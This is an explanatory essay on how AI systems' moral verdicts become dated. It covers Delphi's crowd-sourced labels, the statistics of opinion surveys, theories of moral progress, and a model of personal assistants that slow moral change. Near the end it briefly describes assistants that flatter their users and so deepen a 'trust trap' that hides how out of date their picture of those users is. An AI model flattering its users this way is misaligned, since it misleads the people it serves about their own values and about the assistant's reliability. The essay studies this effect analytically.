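# Telling lasting moral change from passing swings of opinion when updating an AI's moral verdicts

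## How an AI's moral verdicts become dated

Many AI systems pass moral verdicts, classing an act or a policy as right, wrong or acceptable. For example, a chatbot advises a user that reading a partner's messages would be a breach of trust, or a content filter removes a joke as demeaning. The developers of these systems have no agreed moral theory to work from, so they draw the verdicts from human judgments collected at a particular time. Moral opinion then changes, and a verdict that most people shared when the developers gathered their data may look harsh, lax or odd a decade later.

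Updating such a system is routine for tax rates or street names but harder for moral opinion, because some shifts in opinion don't last. A durable change outlasts whatever set it off. A swing follows a scandal, a fashion or one party's change of line and reverses within a few years. The two can look identical in a single poll taken while the shift is under way.

### Where the verdicts come from

The most direct way to teach an AI moral verdicts is to pay people to label examples. Workers on an online platform read short descriptions of conduct, such as running a blender at five in the morning, and label each one as good, bad or a matter of choice. A program then learns to predict their labels. Another method stores whole cases. For example, a committee of doctors agrees on the right answers to a set of past dilemmas, and the system judges a new dilemma by comparing it with those.

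Chatbots get much of their moral tone from preference ratings. Raters compare answers and pick the better one, and developers train a second program, the reward model, on those choices. The reward model then steers the chatbot's further training towards answers that people prefer. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) lists this step among the standard stages of building generative AI. Raters can make moral judgments without being asked a moral question, as when they prefer the gentler of two answers about divorce.

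Developers can also write down principles and train a model to follow them. Even if a principle like "do not cause pain" lasts for centuries, the model's application of it can become dated, because the model learns what counts as pain, and whose pain counts, from the texts and ratings of a particular period.

### Delphi, from label to verdict

Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put online in 2021, is a good example because its makers published so much about it. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on their Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations assembled from existing datasets. About 87 percent of the examples derive from *Social Chemistry 101*, for which Forbes and colleagues (2020) gathered 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit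 forums (one for confessions, one where users ask whether they have behaved badly), a collection of short stories and the archives of the American advice column *Dear Abby*. Crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am".

The smaller sources supplied short moral stories, offensive online posts and a set of clear-cut cases whose compilers deliberately left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. All of these datasets appeared in 2020 or 2021, so every judgment in the original training data dates from 2021 or earlier, and some of the situations are older. The labels also came from a narrow group of people, whom *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes as mainly educated, white crowd workers in the United States.

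A user types in a situation and Delphi returns a class (positive, negative or discretionary) with a short phrase. It returns "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child". Delphi can also accept or reject a general statement, such as "women cannot be scientists".

Delphi's answers matched the human verdict on 92.8 percent of examples held out from training. This score measures agreement with people from the same years as the training labels. If opinion on some subject reversed completely in 2023, the score would stay the same, because the test answers are as old as the training answers. Maghool and Ceravolo object more generally that this kind of scoring treats the labels as objective truth. High scores also don't hold up well when the cases are changed. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive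 Ethics Modeling*, took a classifier that scored 99.8 percent on one of Delphi's source datasets and changed three to five words in each story so that the right answer flipped. Accuracy fell to as low as 51 percent, which is close to chance.

General-purpose chatbots long ago overtook Delphi as the place where people bring moral questions. Its makers, who never meant it as an adviser, have kept working on the subject. The 2025 article describes a variant that combines the learned judgments with ten written moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024), by some of the same researchers, studies the values of individual people instead of pooled judgments.

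The labels have outlasted the system. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues still offer the Norm Bank to anyone who fills in a form, and *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses 400 of the rules from 2020 to study newer language models. Old labels tend to stay in use because they are free and new ones cost money.

### How a label goes out of date

Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, call the system "a neural snapshot of its training data" and warn against relying on historical data that may be obsolete. They also mention that smoking in enclosed spaces was once normal in much of the world. If someone had collected labels in an office in 1960, "lighting a cigarette at your desk" would have been labelled "it's fine". A system trained on that label would now be plainly wrong about what people think. For some years in between, its verdict would have been contested, matching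 the views of some people in the office but not others, even though the output stayed the same.

An opinion survey has a partial defence against this. Jiang and colleagues liken Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries for their moral views since 1981. But a survey result comes with a year and a population attached. "It's rude" comes with neither, and a reader will naturally take it as a statement about now. (Whether such an output can count as mere description at all is the point on which Talat and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, attacked the project.)

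The clearest account of how present-day models become dated comes from law. Courts measure carelessness and consent against an imaginary "reasonable person", and Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested whether language models could help judges learn what real people consider reasonable. Across three experiments with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, the models' answers mostly leaned the same way as those of human subjects in earlier studies, though the effects were often the wrong size. Arbel warns that legal standards evolve while training data "freeze societal norms at a historical moment", so a model reflects past majorities and not present ones. Arbel calls this "democratic lag" and asks whether a negligence judgment in 2025 should rest on a model whose training data predate the #MeToo movement or the pandemic.

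One of Arbel's own experiments suggests how the lag could do harm. People judge a failure to take a precaution much more harshly if they learn that 90 percent of others take it than if they learn that 10 percent do, and the models showed the same pattern. If a precaution was rare when a model's training data ended but has since become routine, the model will presumably assume it is still rare unless the user says otherwise, and so excuse a lapse that most people now condemn. Arbel argues for the lag but does not measure it. The experiments compare models with people rather than older opinion with newer, so they don't show how far a given model trails the public or on which subjects.

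A dated label can affect many answers besides its own, because these systems learn patterns from their labels. When Jiang and colleagues trained on only a thousandth of the Norm Bank, roughly 1,400 examples, accuracy reached 86.9 percent. A modest number of judgments can therefore determine a great many answers, including those to questions no worker ever saw. If the judgments carry an attitude that has since faded, the answers will carry it too, and correcting one label will not correct the pattern. If many systems keep repeating one period's answers to the public, the result may be value lock-in, the freezing of that period's values.

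Arbel proposes marking each model with its knowledge cutoff date, keeping models away from subjects on which attitudes are changing fast, and retraining where necessary. Retraining needs new human judgments, and institutions are slow to pay for those. Arbel's example is the US Federal Trade Commission, which in 2020 reviewed its rules on "Made in the USA" labels using a consumer survey that was a quarter of a century old.

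Jiang and colleagues partly updated Delphi once. They picked 78,131 queries that the public had typed into the online demo, many of them about gender, race or other social identities, and asked at least three workers to correct the answer to each. They then trained a new version, Delphi+, on the enlarged data. On a test of whether the system would grant the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to 213 different groups, errors fell from 1.30 to 0.68 percent. The researchers wanted to reduce bias, not to track opinion, but any update would follow the same procedure. Developers choose which subjects get new labels, and the rest keep their old ones.

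### Mistaken and missed updates

A mistaken update changes a verdict to follow a shift in opinion that turns out to be temporary or wrong. A missed update keeps an old verdict after a lasting and justified change.

An invented case shows why developers cannot simply minimise both the risk of following a passing swing and the risk of keeping a dated verdict. A chatbot judges it wrong to post a video of a stranger without asking. When raters supplied the labels, 70 percent of adults agreed. Some years later, a survey finds that only 44 percent do. The developers run the survey every year and could adopt a quick rule, which changes the verdict after one survey with a majority on the other side, or a slow rule, which requires three such surveys in a row.

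If the shift is a passing swing, agreement might go from 44 percent to 47 and then, in the third year, back up to 61. Under the quick rule, the chatbot tells people for two years that the videos are fine, and then the developers have to reverse the change. Under the slow rule, the verdict correctly stays the same. If the shift is lasting and justified, agreement might instead go from 44 percent to 43 and then 41. The quick rule is then correct from the start, but under the slow rule the chatbot gives users an outdated, wrong answer until the third survey. Requiring ten surveys would screen out more swings but delay every sound change for a decade.

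Let *q* be the probability that the shift is a swing or an error, and assume that otherwise it is durable and justified. Changing the verdict now is a mistaken update with probability *q*, and keeping it is a missed update with probability 1 − *q*. If a mistaken update does harm *a* and a missed update does harm *b*, changing the verdict does less expected harm when *qa* < (1 − *q*)*b*, or equivalently when *q* < *b*/(*a* + *b*). If the harms are equal, the developers should change the verdict when *q* is below one half. If they think a mistaken update is three times as bad, they should wait until *q* is below one quarter. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so developers need better evidence about *q* to reduce both.

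Evidence for updating an AI's moral verdict has to show that a shift in opinion is an improvement, as well as that it will last. A shift can last for fifty years and still be a change for the worse, in which case updating the AI to follow it was a mistake from the start.

### Reading a shift in opinion

Most of the evidence comes from surveys. The simplest kind for this purpose is the repeated survey, which puts the same question to a fresh sample of the population every year or every few years. The wording has to stay identical, because even a single word can matter. For example, Delphi's errors on the human rights test dropped from 1.30 to 0.19 percent when Jiang and colleagues changed statements like "poor people have the right to own property" to "poor people should have the right to own property".

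Even with fixed wording, survey results vary by chance because each sample includes different people. The resulting gap between a sample and the population is called sampling error. For a random sample of 1,000 and an answer near 50 percent, the usual margin is about 3 points either way, and two such surveys have to differ by more than about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Chance alone could therefore explain the rise from 44 to 47 percent in the invented case.

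Labels for AI systems usually rest on far fewer people. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* uses 50 raters for each of its 400 rules, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If three raters decide by majority vote, a view that 60 percent of the population holds will lose about 35 percent of the time. These figures assume random samples, which crowd workers are not. If a developer buys new labels from a younger or more urban group of workers than last time, the verdicts may shift even though nobody has changed their mind.

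A survey that draws a new sample each time can measure a change in average opinion, but it can't identify which individuals changed their minds. For that, researchers use a panel, a survey that questions the same people repeatedly. A panel might reveal that a 5-point drop came from 5 percent of people changing their minds in one direction, or from 20 percent changing one way and 15 percent the other. The second result would suggest a much less settled public. However, people drop out of panels, and those who stay may differ from those who leave.

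Average opinion can also shift without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. This is called cohort replacement (a cohort is a group of people born around the same time). Suppose 70 percent of the oldest adults think posting the stranger's video is wrong, compared with 30 percent of those just coming of age, and over ten years the newcomers replace 15 percent of the adult population. Agreement then falls by 0.15 × 40, or 6 percentage points. A repeated survey can detect this drop, but a panel that follows only its original members can't, because it doesn't include the newcomers.

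## Lasting change, passing swing and moral progress

People sometimes answer the same moral question differently, even a few days apart. If a fifth of a survey panel's members have switched sides since last year, some have changed their minds, while others would have switched back if asked again a few days later. The second kind of switch is noise, because the person's answers vary while their settled disposition, which researchers try to measure with long-running panels, stays the same. Swings and lasting changes, by contrast, are shifts in the opinion of a whole population.

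### Noise in one person's answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how steady people's moral answers are, because AI developers usually collect them only once. They asked members of the public which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts about the patient: child dependents, years of life the transplant would add, past drinking, violent crimes, obesity, likely working hours afterwards, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejection.

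Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and patients to keep people from answering from memory. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the results cover only the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and these people are probably more careful than average.

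On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers least when seven facts favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They changed them more often when the facts were evenly split, and people who weighed many facts did so more often than people who weighed few. Keswani and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the changes are not just random. But random noise would also change answers mostly on hard pairs, since a small shift can only flip a decision that was already close.

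Noise on this scale can make a panel survey badly overstate how many people changed their minds. Suppose everyone departs from their usual answer 10 percent of the time, at random. Two interviews with the same person will then disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent. If people do so 20 percent of the time, the figure is 32 percent, so nearly a third of the panel would seem to have changed sides when nobody had. Average opinion would hardly move, because the switches in each direction cancel out.

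To test whether people had also changed how they decided, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often the models from different sessions made the same predictions. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, but only weakly (a correlation of −0.12). They then divided the participants at the median for steadiness of answers and at the median for steadiness of models.

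| | Steady models | Shifting models |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady answers** | 147 people, who used few facts and relied increasingly on the most important one | 49 people, who began with more facts and then narrowed down in the same way |
| **Unsteady answers** | 55 people, who weighed many facts throughout | 153 people, who weighed the most facts and kept changing how much each one counted |

The two measures overlap a good deal. A model fitted to 60 noisy choices will also be noisy, so some of the 153 people in the last group may have had a stable way of deciding but applied it erratically.

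AI models had more trouble predicting these people's choices. With a small neural network trained on each person's own choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group unsteady on both measures than for the group steady on both. With a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled choices, the gap was 5 points, though GPT-2 did worse than the individual networks for every group. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of someone's settled view will miss the answers that depart from it. But the researchers also trained networks on single sessions from people in the least steady group. In three of the four sessions they tried, errors tended to increase over the later questions, which constant noise would not cause.

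### Reflection or fatigue

The people who came to rely on fewer facts could have done so for two reasons. Anyone who completed all five sessions made 300 choices, and some participants may have grown tired and fallen back on an easy rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever would gain the most years. Others may have realised, after a hundred hard cases, that they cared most about years of life. In both cases, many facts would affect the early choices and one fact would dominate the later ones. A developer would want to train on the early answers if the cause was fatigue and on the late ones if it was reflection. More choices of the same kind wouldn't show which it was, because the record doesn't include the person's reason for changing.

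Keswani and colleagues see the same ambiguity in people who kept weighing many facts to the end. These people may not have formed a view yet, or they may think each decision about a kidney deserves a fresh look.

Asking for reasons helps somewhat. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study by some of the same researchers, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter after the interviewer asked them to explain themselves. Another came to treat working hours as a clue to the patient's quality of life after the transplant. An interviewer can hear a reason change someone's view, which a list of choices can't show. But people's accounts of their own reasoning aren't fully reliable either. In the larger study, participants with the steadiest answers tended to name more facts as important than they seemed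 to use in their choices.

All of this happened within days. Even *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study of the same kind, followed people for only two weeks. The kidney studies show how much answers can vary before public opinion has had time to change.

### Lasting is not the same as better

A durable change outlasts its cause. For example, people may stay relaxed about posting videos of strangers long after the prank show that made it look harmless has ended. Durability is harder to judge when the cause never goes away. An opinion that depends on a country being rich may last as long as the country stays rich, and nobody will find out whether it could have survived a long depression.

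A shift can be for the better or for the worse whether or not it lasts, as four historical cases show. People of most political outlooks now agree on these cases. They are changes in law and official practice, since nobody was running opinion polls at the time.

| | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Lasting** | The abolition of slavery, which is now illegal in every country | Racial segregation laws in the American South, which spread in the late nineteenth century and stood until the 1960s |
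| **Passing** | France's abolition of slavery in its colonies in 1794, which Napoleon reversed in 1802 | The Salem witch trials of 1692, in which Massachusetts hanged 19 people, and for which the colony held a day of repentance in 1697 |

Other cases are harder to classify. Eugenics remained respectable for decades, and Prohibition in the United States lasted 13 years, which is long for a passing swing but short for a lasting change.

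The French case is awkward for anyone updating an AI. Developers who can't tell whether a moral change is for the better might reasonably count every update that follows a swing as a mistake. By that rule, a system that began condemning slavery in 1794 made a mistake, and one that went back to accepting slavery in 1802 corrected that mistake. France abolished slavery again in 1848, this time for good. A developer in 1802 who looked only at how long the change had lasted would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

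### What would count as progress

In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer defines moral progress as things getting morally better. For Sauer, what makes them better is a moral question that no definition can answer. In *What Is Moral Progress?*, Buchanan and Powell use a stricter definition, counting a change as progress in the full sense only if people's moral capacities improved or helped to bring it about.

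A change justifies updating an AI's moral verdicts only if moral judgment itself has improved. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of murder in Europe, which has fallen sharply since about 1450. Buchanan and Powell attribute this largely to states getting better at keeping the peace, not to a change in how people felt about killing. The fall is welcome, but it gives no reason to revise the verdict that murder is wrong.

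Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what moral improvement is. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and that opinion improves as it gets closer to them. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, offers historical evidence for this. Over several centuries, opinion on slavery, torture, war, women's votes and colonial rule has moved towards what Huemer calls liberal values, meaning the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to needless violence. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that these values are correct and people are slowly discovering this, much as they discovered the age of the Earth. On this view, a change is evidence of progress if it fits a coherent pattern across many issues and separate societies arrive at it over time.

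In a reply, Robin Hanson's *Testing Moral Progress* argues that growing wealth explains the pattern better. Richer countries hold more of these values, countries adopt more as they get richer, and an unusual jump in wealth goes with an unusual jump in the values. Hanson also points out that rational learning shouldn't produce a steady trend. If someone expects tomorrow's evidence to make them more confident of a claim, they should already be more confident today. Today's confidence should equal the expected value of tomorrow's, *p*ₜ = E[*p*ₜ₊₁], so a rational person's confidence should change unpredictably as the evidence comes in.

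The argument is strongest for a single person who keeps up with the evidence. If an insight takes generations to reach everyone, average opinion can move steadily in one direction while each individual reasons well. However, Hanson thinks that people who roughly know what others believe should learn from them, which would leave less room for such delays. Hopster (2019) also argues, in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, that the history makes better sense without moral truths. A realist needn't think the truth is liberal, either. Sauer and colleagues note that Alasdair MacIntyre argued that the Enlightenment left Western morality incoherent, so a modern trend that Huemer reads as discovery could also be a long loss of understanding.

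Philip Kitcher's view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, does not rely on moral truths of this kind. He treats morality as a kind of social technology, which early humans developed because groups fell apart when members ignored one another's interests. Progress means solving such problems, and it has no final destination. A new rule counts as progress if everyone affected would accept it in a well-informed discussion where each took the others' interests seriously. Evidence of progress would therefore include complaints that stop because the people who made them are satisfied, not because they are afraid or worn down.

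But people disagree about what the problems are. In *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, Fuerstein (2025) makes this objection to Rahel Jaeggi's related theory, which defines progress as learning from experience. Supporters of a crackdown on immigration say experience has taught them that mass immigration erodes social unity. Their opponents, including Fuerstein, think these supporters have failed to learn. Each side relies on a prior view of a good society, so calling a shift "learning" can't settle whether it was progress.

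Peter Singer's more specific standard is that people make moral progress when they widen the circle of those whose interests count, from family and tribe to nation, humanity and animals. This is relatively easy to check, since a researcher can see whether a group that people used to ignore now gets equal consideration. But the standard doesn't cover every case. Sauer and colleagues mention lending money at interest, which people once condemned and now mostly accept. If that change was progress, it happened without widening the circle. The standard is also hard to apply when people disagree about who belongs in the circle. Opponents of abortion want to include the fetus, while many supporters deny that a fetus has interests of the relevant kind and say that the law has long given too little weight to women's interests.

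Elizabeth Anderson looks instead at how a change came about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, Anderson argues that people with unaccountable power tend to be blind to the wrongs they commit, and that better arguments alone seldom correct this. Protest and resistance can force them to face objections they had been able to ignore, as the campaign against slavery did in Britain. A change is more likely to be progress if it followed the exposure of a bias or a false belief, and less likely if people adopted it while refusing to hear those it hurt. Of the four accounts, this is the one that relies on evidence a developer might realistically collect. It still depends on moral assumptions, because deciding whose objections deserve a hearing requires a view about who counts.

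In the case of the stranger's video, where disapproval fell from 70 to 44 percent, these accounts would have a researcher investigate different questions, none of which is whether the figure stays at 44. Someone following Huemer would check whether other societies were moving the same way and whether the shift fitted a wider pattern. Someone following Kitcher would interview people who had appeared in such videos to find out whether they still minded. A follower of Singer would check whether the public was giving those strangers' interests more weight or less, and a follower of Anderson would examine whether people had corrected a mistake about the harm or had just stopped listening to complaints.

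### Why every age can look like the high point

One general reason to distrust judgments of progress is that any drift looks like progress from its endpoint. Suppose that a society's values take a random step each year, with no preferred direction. If each step has variance *s*², the expected squared distance between the values of year *t* and those of the present year *T* is *s*²(*T* − *t*), so the further back people look, the more past values tend to differ from their own. If they judge by their own values, history will look like a long climb towards the truth. People in any other year would see a similar climb, ending with themselves. The expected squared distance grows in the same way into the future, so their descendants' values will on average drift away from theirs, which they would see as decline.

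The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Charles Larmore and Jesse Prinz, who have raised versions of this objection. Larmore regards stories of progress as a form of self-congratulation. Prinz thinks that what people call moral progress is really conversion from one set of values to another, and that converts naturally approve of their new values. He allows that a change can be an improvement in ways that aren't strictly moral, for example by making a society more stable or its members better off.

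Sauer replies that people also judge old science by present standards, and nobody concludes that physics has merely drifted. Sauer adds that new moral views usually grow out of old ones. Modern biology developed within a religious outlook whose defenders came to find it inadequate by their own standards, and moral change can work in a similar way. This answers the picture of two unconnected moral codes that condemn each other. It is less effective against slow drift, because bad changes also grow out of earlier views. The important part of the reply is the appeal to people's own earlier standards, which requires checking in each case whether defenders of the old view gave it up because they could no longer square it with their other beliefs, or whether they died or lost power.

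Another reply is to separate kinds of change. When a slave goes free, almost anyone who knows the facts, in any century, can agree that the freed person is better off. There is no such agreement about the decline of personal honour, or of close ties with distant cousins. Many people in the past would be appalled by how little their descendants care about either, and it isn't obvious that they would be wrong. So a claim of progress is more secure when it rests on a benefit that earlier people would also have recognised. Even then, the slave owner loses something, and it is a moral judgment that this loss shouldn't count for much.

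Huemer answers more directly that the historical record doesn't look like a random walk. Opinion has moved in the same direction on many issues, in many countries, for a long time, which is good evidence against aimless drift. But a steady push from rising wealth would produce the same record, and a consistent change in opinion can be a change for the worse.

The objection also gives people little reason to hold on to their present views. If there has been moral progress, earlier generations were badly wrong about some things they felt sure of. Sauer and colleagues point out that the present generation may be just as wrong, in which case freezing its verdicts in an AI would be a serious mistake.

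### From "it lasted" to "it was progress"

It is tempting to treat a reform's survival as proof of its merit. Set out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Opinion on some question shifted from one view to another.
2. The new view stayed after the immediate cause of the shift had passed.
3. Shifts that stay are changes for the better.
4. Therefore, the shift was moral progress.

Surveys can support the first two premises. People usually leave out the third, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow. The third premise is false as a universal rule, as the decades of segregation show. A weaker version, that lasting shifts are more likely to be improvements, could still be true. How much it would help depends on how much more often improvements last than other changes do. Suppose half of all shifts are improvements, and 80 percent of improvements last, compared with 60 percent of other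 shifts. Learning that a shift lasted then raises the probability that it was an improvement from 50 percent to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30), or about 57 percent. If improvements and other changes last equally often, the probability doesn't rise at all.

Sauer offers the fullest defence of the weaker version. People copy arrangements that work well for them and move to places that treat them better, so good rules should tend to spread and survive. Sauer's example is the medieval law of Magdeburg, which more than 80 cities copied over several centuries. Among other things, it stopped courts from holding a man responsible for a murder his son had committed. This was fairer, and it probably deterred crime better, because murderers could no longer shift the penalty onto their relatives.

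The mechanism depends on people being able to compare, complain and leave. Slaves could do little of this, which may help explain why slavery lasted for thousands of years. Sauer also quotes Daniel Kelly and Taylor Davis, who point out that punishment can keep any rule in place, cruel or kind. A bad rule can survive even when few people privately support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes research by Cristina Bicchieri which found that campaigns in Sudan about the health risks of female genital cutting failed to end the practice, because families were responding to what they thought others expected of them. Sauer accepts that societies can get stuck in this way, and claims only that history tends towards improvement.

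How much a view's survival counts in its favour therefore depends on why it lasted. Survival is a real test of a view when its critics were free to argue and its victims were free to leave, but not when the view lasted because dissent was risky or because chatbots trained on one year's answers kept repeating those answers to the public.

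## Should an AI follow current opinion? The arguments

A developer who notices a shift in moral opinion can follow it, ignore it or try to work out whether it is an improvement. Some writers think an AI should follow the public because nobody has the authority to overrule the public. Others object that ethics shouldn't come from polls, or that moral change is mostly fashion. Others want AI systems to learn how morals improved in the past and continue that improvement.

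### Following the public

The case for following the public starts from disagreement:

1. Reasonable people disagree about ethics, and no developer can prove that one view is correct.
2. A developer who builds in one view without such proof imposes it on everyone who uses the system.
3. If the people affected have a say in the system's values, the developer no longer imposes anything on them.
4. People change their minds, so their say has to be recent.
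5. Therefore, developers should update an AI's verdicts as opinion changes.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine the first three steps in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. They call the missing proof a "justificatory gap", which supporters of public input hope to fill with a political justification. Delphi's makers reasoned similarly when they trained it on crowd workers' judgments, because they thought scientists shouldn't choose the values alone. The fourth step adds that a chatbot misrepresents people if it presents as common decency a view most of them gave up ten years ago.

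Supporters also claim that the public gives better answers, because people usually know what is good for them and a large group can be more reliable than any of its members. The usual argument for the reliability of large groups is Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time with 1,001 voters and about 98 percent of the time with 10,001. But if each voter is right only 49 percent of the time, the majority of 10,001 is wrong about 98 percent of the time.

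As Steingrüber and Baum point out, real voters rarely judge independently. During a scandal, people react to the same news and to one another, so a thousand answers may contain little more information than a few dozen. Public opinion is therefore least reliable under the conditions that make it swing. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, whereas the case for public input started from doubt that there is one.

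The third step is weaker than it looks, because answering a survey is not taking part in a decision. Someone who tells a pollster that posting a stranger's video is fine hasn't voted on what a chatbot should tell other people. Steingrüber and Baum make the related point that crowdsourced labels and preference ratings are ways of putting values into a system and don't settle who should choose those values, since experts or the public could supply the labels. Voting, deliberation or a panel chosen by lot would give the public a better claim to have decided.

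The most serious objection is that a majority can be wrong about a group it dislikes. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Roma, against whom most people in some parts of Europe are prejudiced. An AI that followed opinion there would repeat the prejudice, and each update would make it match that prejudice more closely.

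Supporters can reply that developers have prejudices too, and that users can't vote developers out. Supporters can also suggest limiting what the public decides. Steingrüber and Baum divide a verdict into finding the relevant reasons, weighing them and combining them. The public might supply reasons, while experts add ones that people overlooked or veto ones that rest on prejudice. This would protect the Roma, but only by letting experts overrule the public, which supporters wanted to avoid.

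### Against taking ethics from a poll

Talat and colleagues think the problem would remain even if nobody were prejudiced. A system trained on people's judgments can at best reproduce what one population thought at one time. That might be useful as a description, but "it's wrong" is guidance on how to act, so the system in effect treats the average view as correct. They compare this with a famous contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close. People could check that guess by weighing the ox, but there is no such check for a moral question.

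Talat and colleagues argue that ethics develops through debate and dissent. Opponents of slavery and supporters of gay rights both started out as minorities, and an AI that averaged the opinions of the time would have ruled against them. Users also have no way to contest the average once it is inside a trained model. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy". They would rather have engineers make machines safe the way a seat belt is safe, without having the machines make moral judgments.

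That advice is hard to apply to systems already in use. A content filter has to remove a post or leave it up, and either choice reflects a standard, but a chatbot can often set out the arguments on each side and leave the verdict to the user. The appeal to dissent also doesn't favour any particular direction of change, because people who resist a new norm are dissenters too, and some of them will turn out to be right.

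A defender of polls might answer that debate moves opinion, so an AI that follows opinion also follows the debate, with a short delay. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that the AI would change the debate. They expect companies to build in prevailing norms, because companies want people to trust their products and people trust machines whose judgments match their own. They think people will then hand over moral decisions to these machines, much as some non-religious Jews ask a rabbi to decide a medical dilemma for them. But in their account, moral progress has come from minorities who won over the majority by argument, example and self-sacrifice, and minorities have less chance to influence decisions that people hand to machines.

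They find a parallel in English employment law. Judges and legislators shaped it for masters and servants. Later rules built on the earlier ones, and parts of the old framework survived after they no longer suited the times. Machines could also make it easier for people to ignore their own ideals. Someone who claims to care about the environment but flies every month may feel better about the next trip if a supposedly ethical assistant, trained on what people usually do, approves it.

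Kenward and Sinclair argue that building in more progressive values wouldn't solve the problem. An engineer who picks one vision of progress from many has even less of a mandate than one who copies the majority. Users may also reject the AI's advice, because people tend to resent those who seem to act morally superior and to discount outsiders' opinions, and a machine could provoke both reactions.

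Much of this case rests on analogy, and Kenward and Sinclair acknowledged in 2021 that few machines were yet making moral decisions. Later experiments show that machines can influence people, as the argument requires. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, for at least two months. But the conversations worked by giving reasons, which weakens another part of the case, because Kenward and Sinclair had expected this to be among the least effective methods. Conspiracy theories are mostly about facts, however, and people may be harder to persuade about morals.

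### How assistants could slow moral change

Regular updates look like a cure for value lock-in, since an AI that keeps learning can't stay stuck in one year's opinions. The lock-in argument is strongest when it grants the updates and shows that the AI can still hold people back. Tomašev and colleagues make this case with a mathematical model in which everyone has a personal assistant. *V* stands for a person's values, *M* for the assistant's model of those values, and *E* for the values that would serve the person best in present conditions. At each step, the assistant's model changes by the rule

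*M*(*t* + 1) = (1 − λ)*M*(*t*) + λ*V*(*t*)

where λ is the share of the new model that comes from the person's present values. The assistant also influences the person, whose values move towards the assistant's model by α(*M* − *V*). Experience moves the same person towards *E* by *w*(*E* − *V*). The full model adds the influence of friends and some random variation.

Suppose someone used to rate a practice 80 out of 100 for wrongness but now rates it 50, and that α and λ are both 0.1. The assistant's estimate falls from 80 to 77, while its influence raises the person's rating from 50 to 53. The assistant slows the change because its estimate still reflects what the person used to think, even though nobody programmed it to defend old values.

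Tomašev and colleagues calculate how many steps people lag behind when conditions change at a steady speed. Without an assistant, the delay is 1/*w* steps. With one, it is (α + λ)/(λ*w*) steps, or 1 + α/λ times as long. At the model's default settings (α = λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the assistant doubles the delay from 20 steps to 40. If the assistant learns more slowly, with λ at 0.02, the delay is 120 steps.

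People in the model are unlikely to notice, because the assistant is only 1/λ steps behind its user (10 at the default settings), however strong its influence. Users rely on an assistant as long as it matches their own values, so they keep using it while both fall behind. The researchers call this a trust trap. An assistant that flatters its users makes the trap worse, because they then find it harder to tell that its picture of them is out of date.

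They also simulated sudden changes in conditions for 1,000 people with assistants. The stronger the assistants' influence, the longer people took to recover, and recovery slowed sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. The researchers describe strongly influenced people as trapped, but they also prove that any such displacement in the basic model eventually fades. At the default settings, their equations imply that the slowest-closing part of the gap shrinks by about two-thirds in 20 steps without an assistant, 46 steps when α is 0.1, and 128 steps when α is 0.5.

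The delay has wider effects if conditions depend partly on opinion, for example because legislators wait for public support before they change a law. People then hold back institutions, which give people less to adapt to. If institutions respond to opinion as quickly as people respond to conditions, the whole society changes at half the speed it otherwise would. Adding assistants at the default settings lowers that fraction to a third. Tomašev and colleagues call the effect double stagnation.

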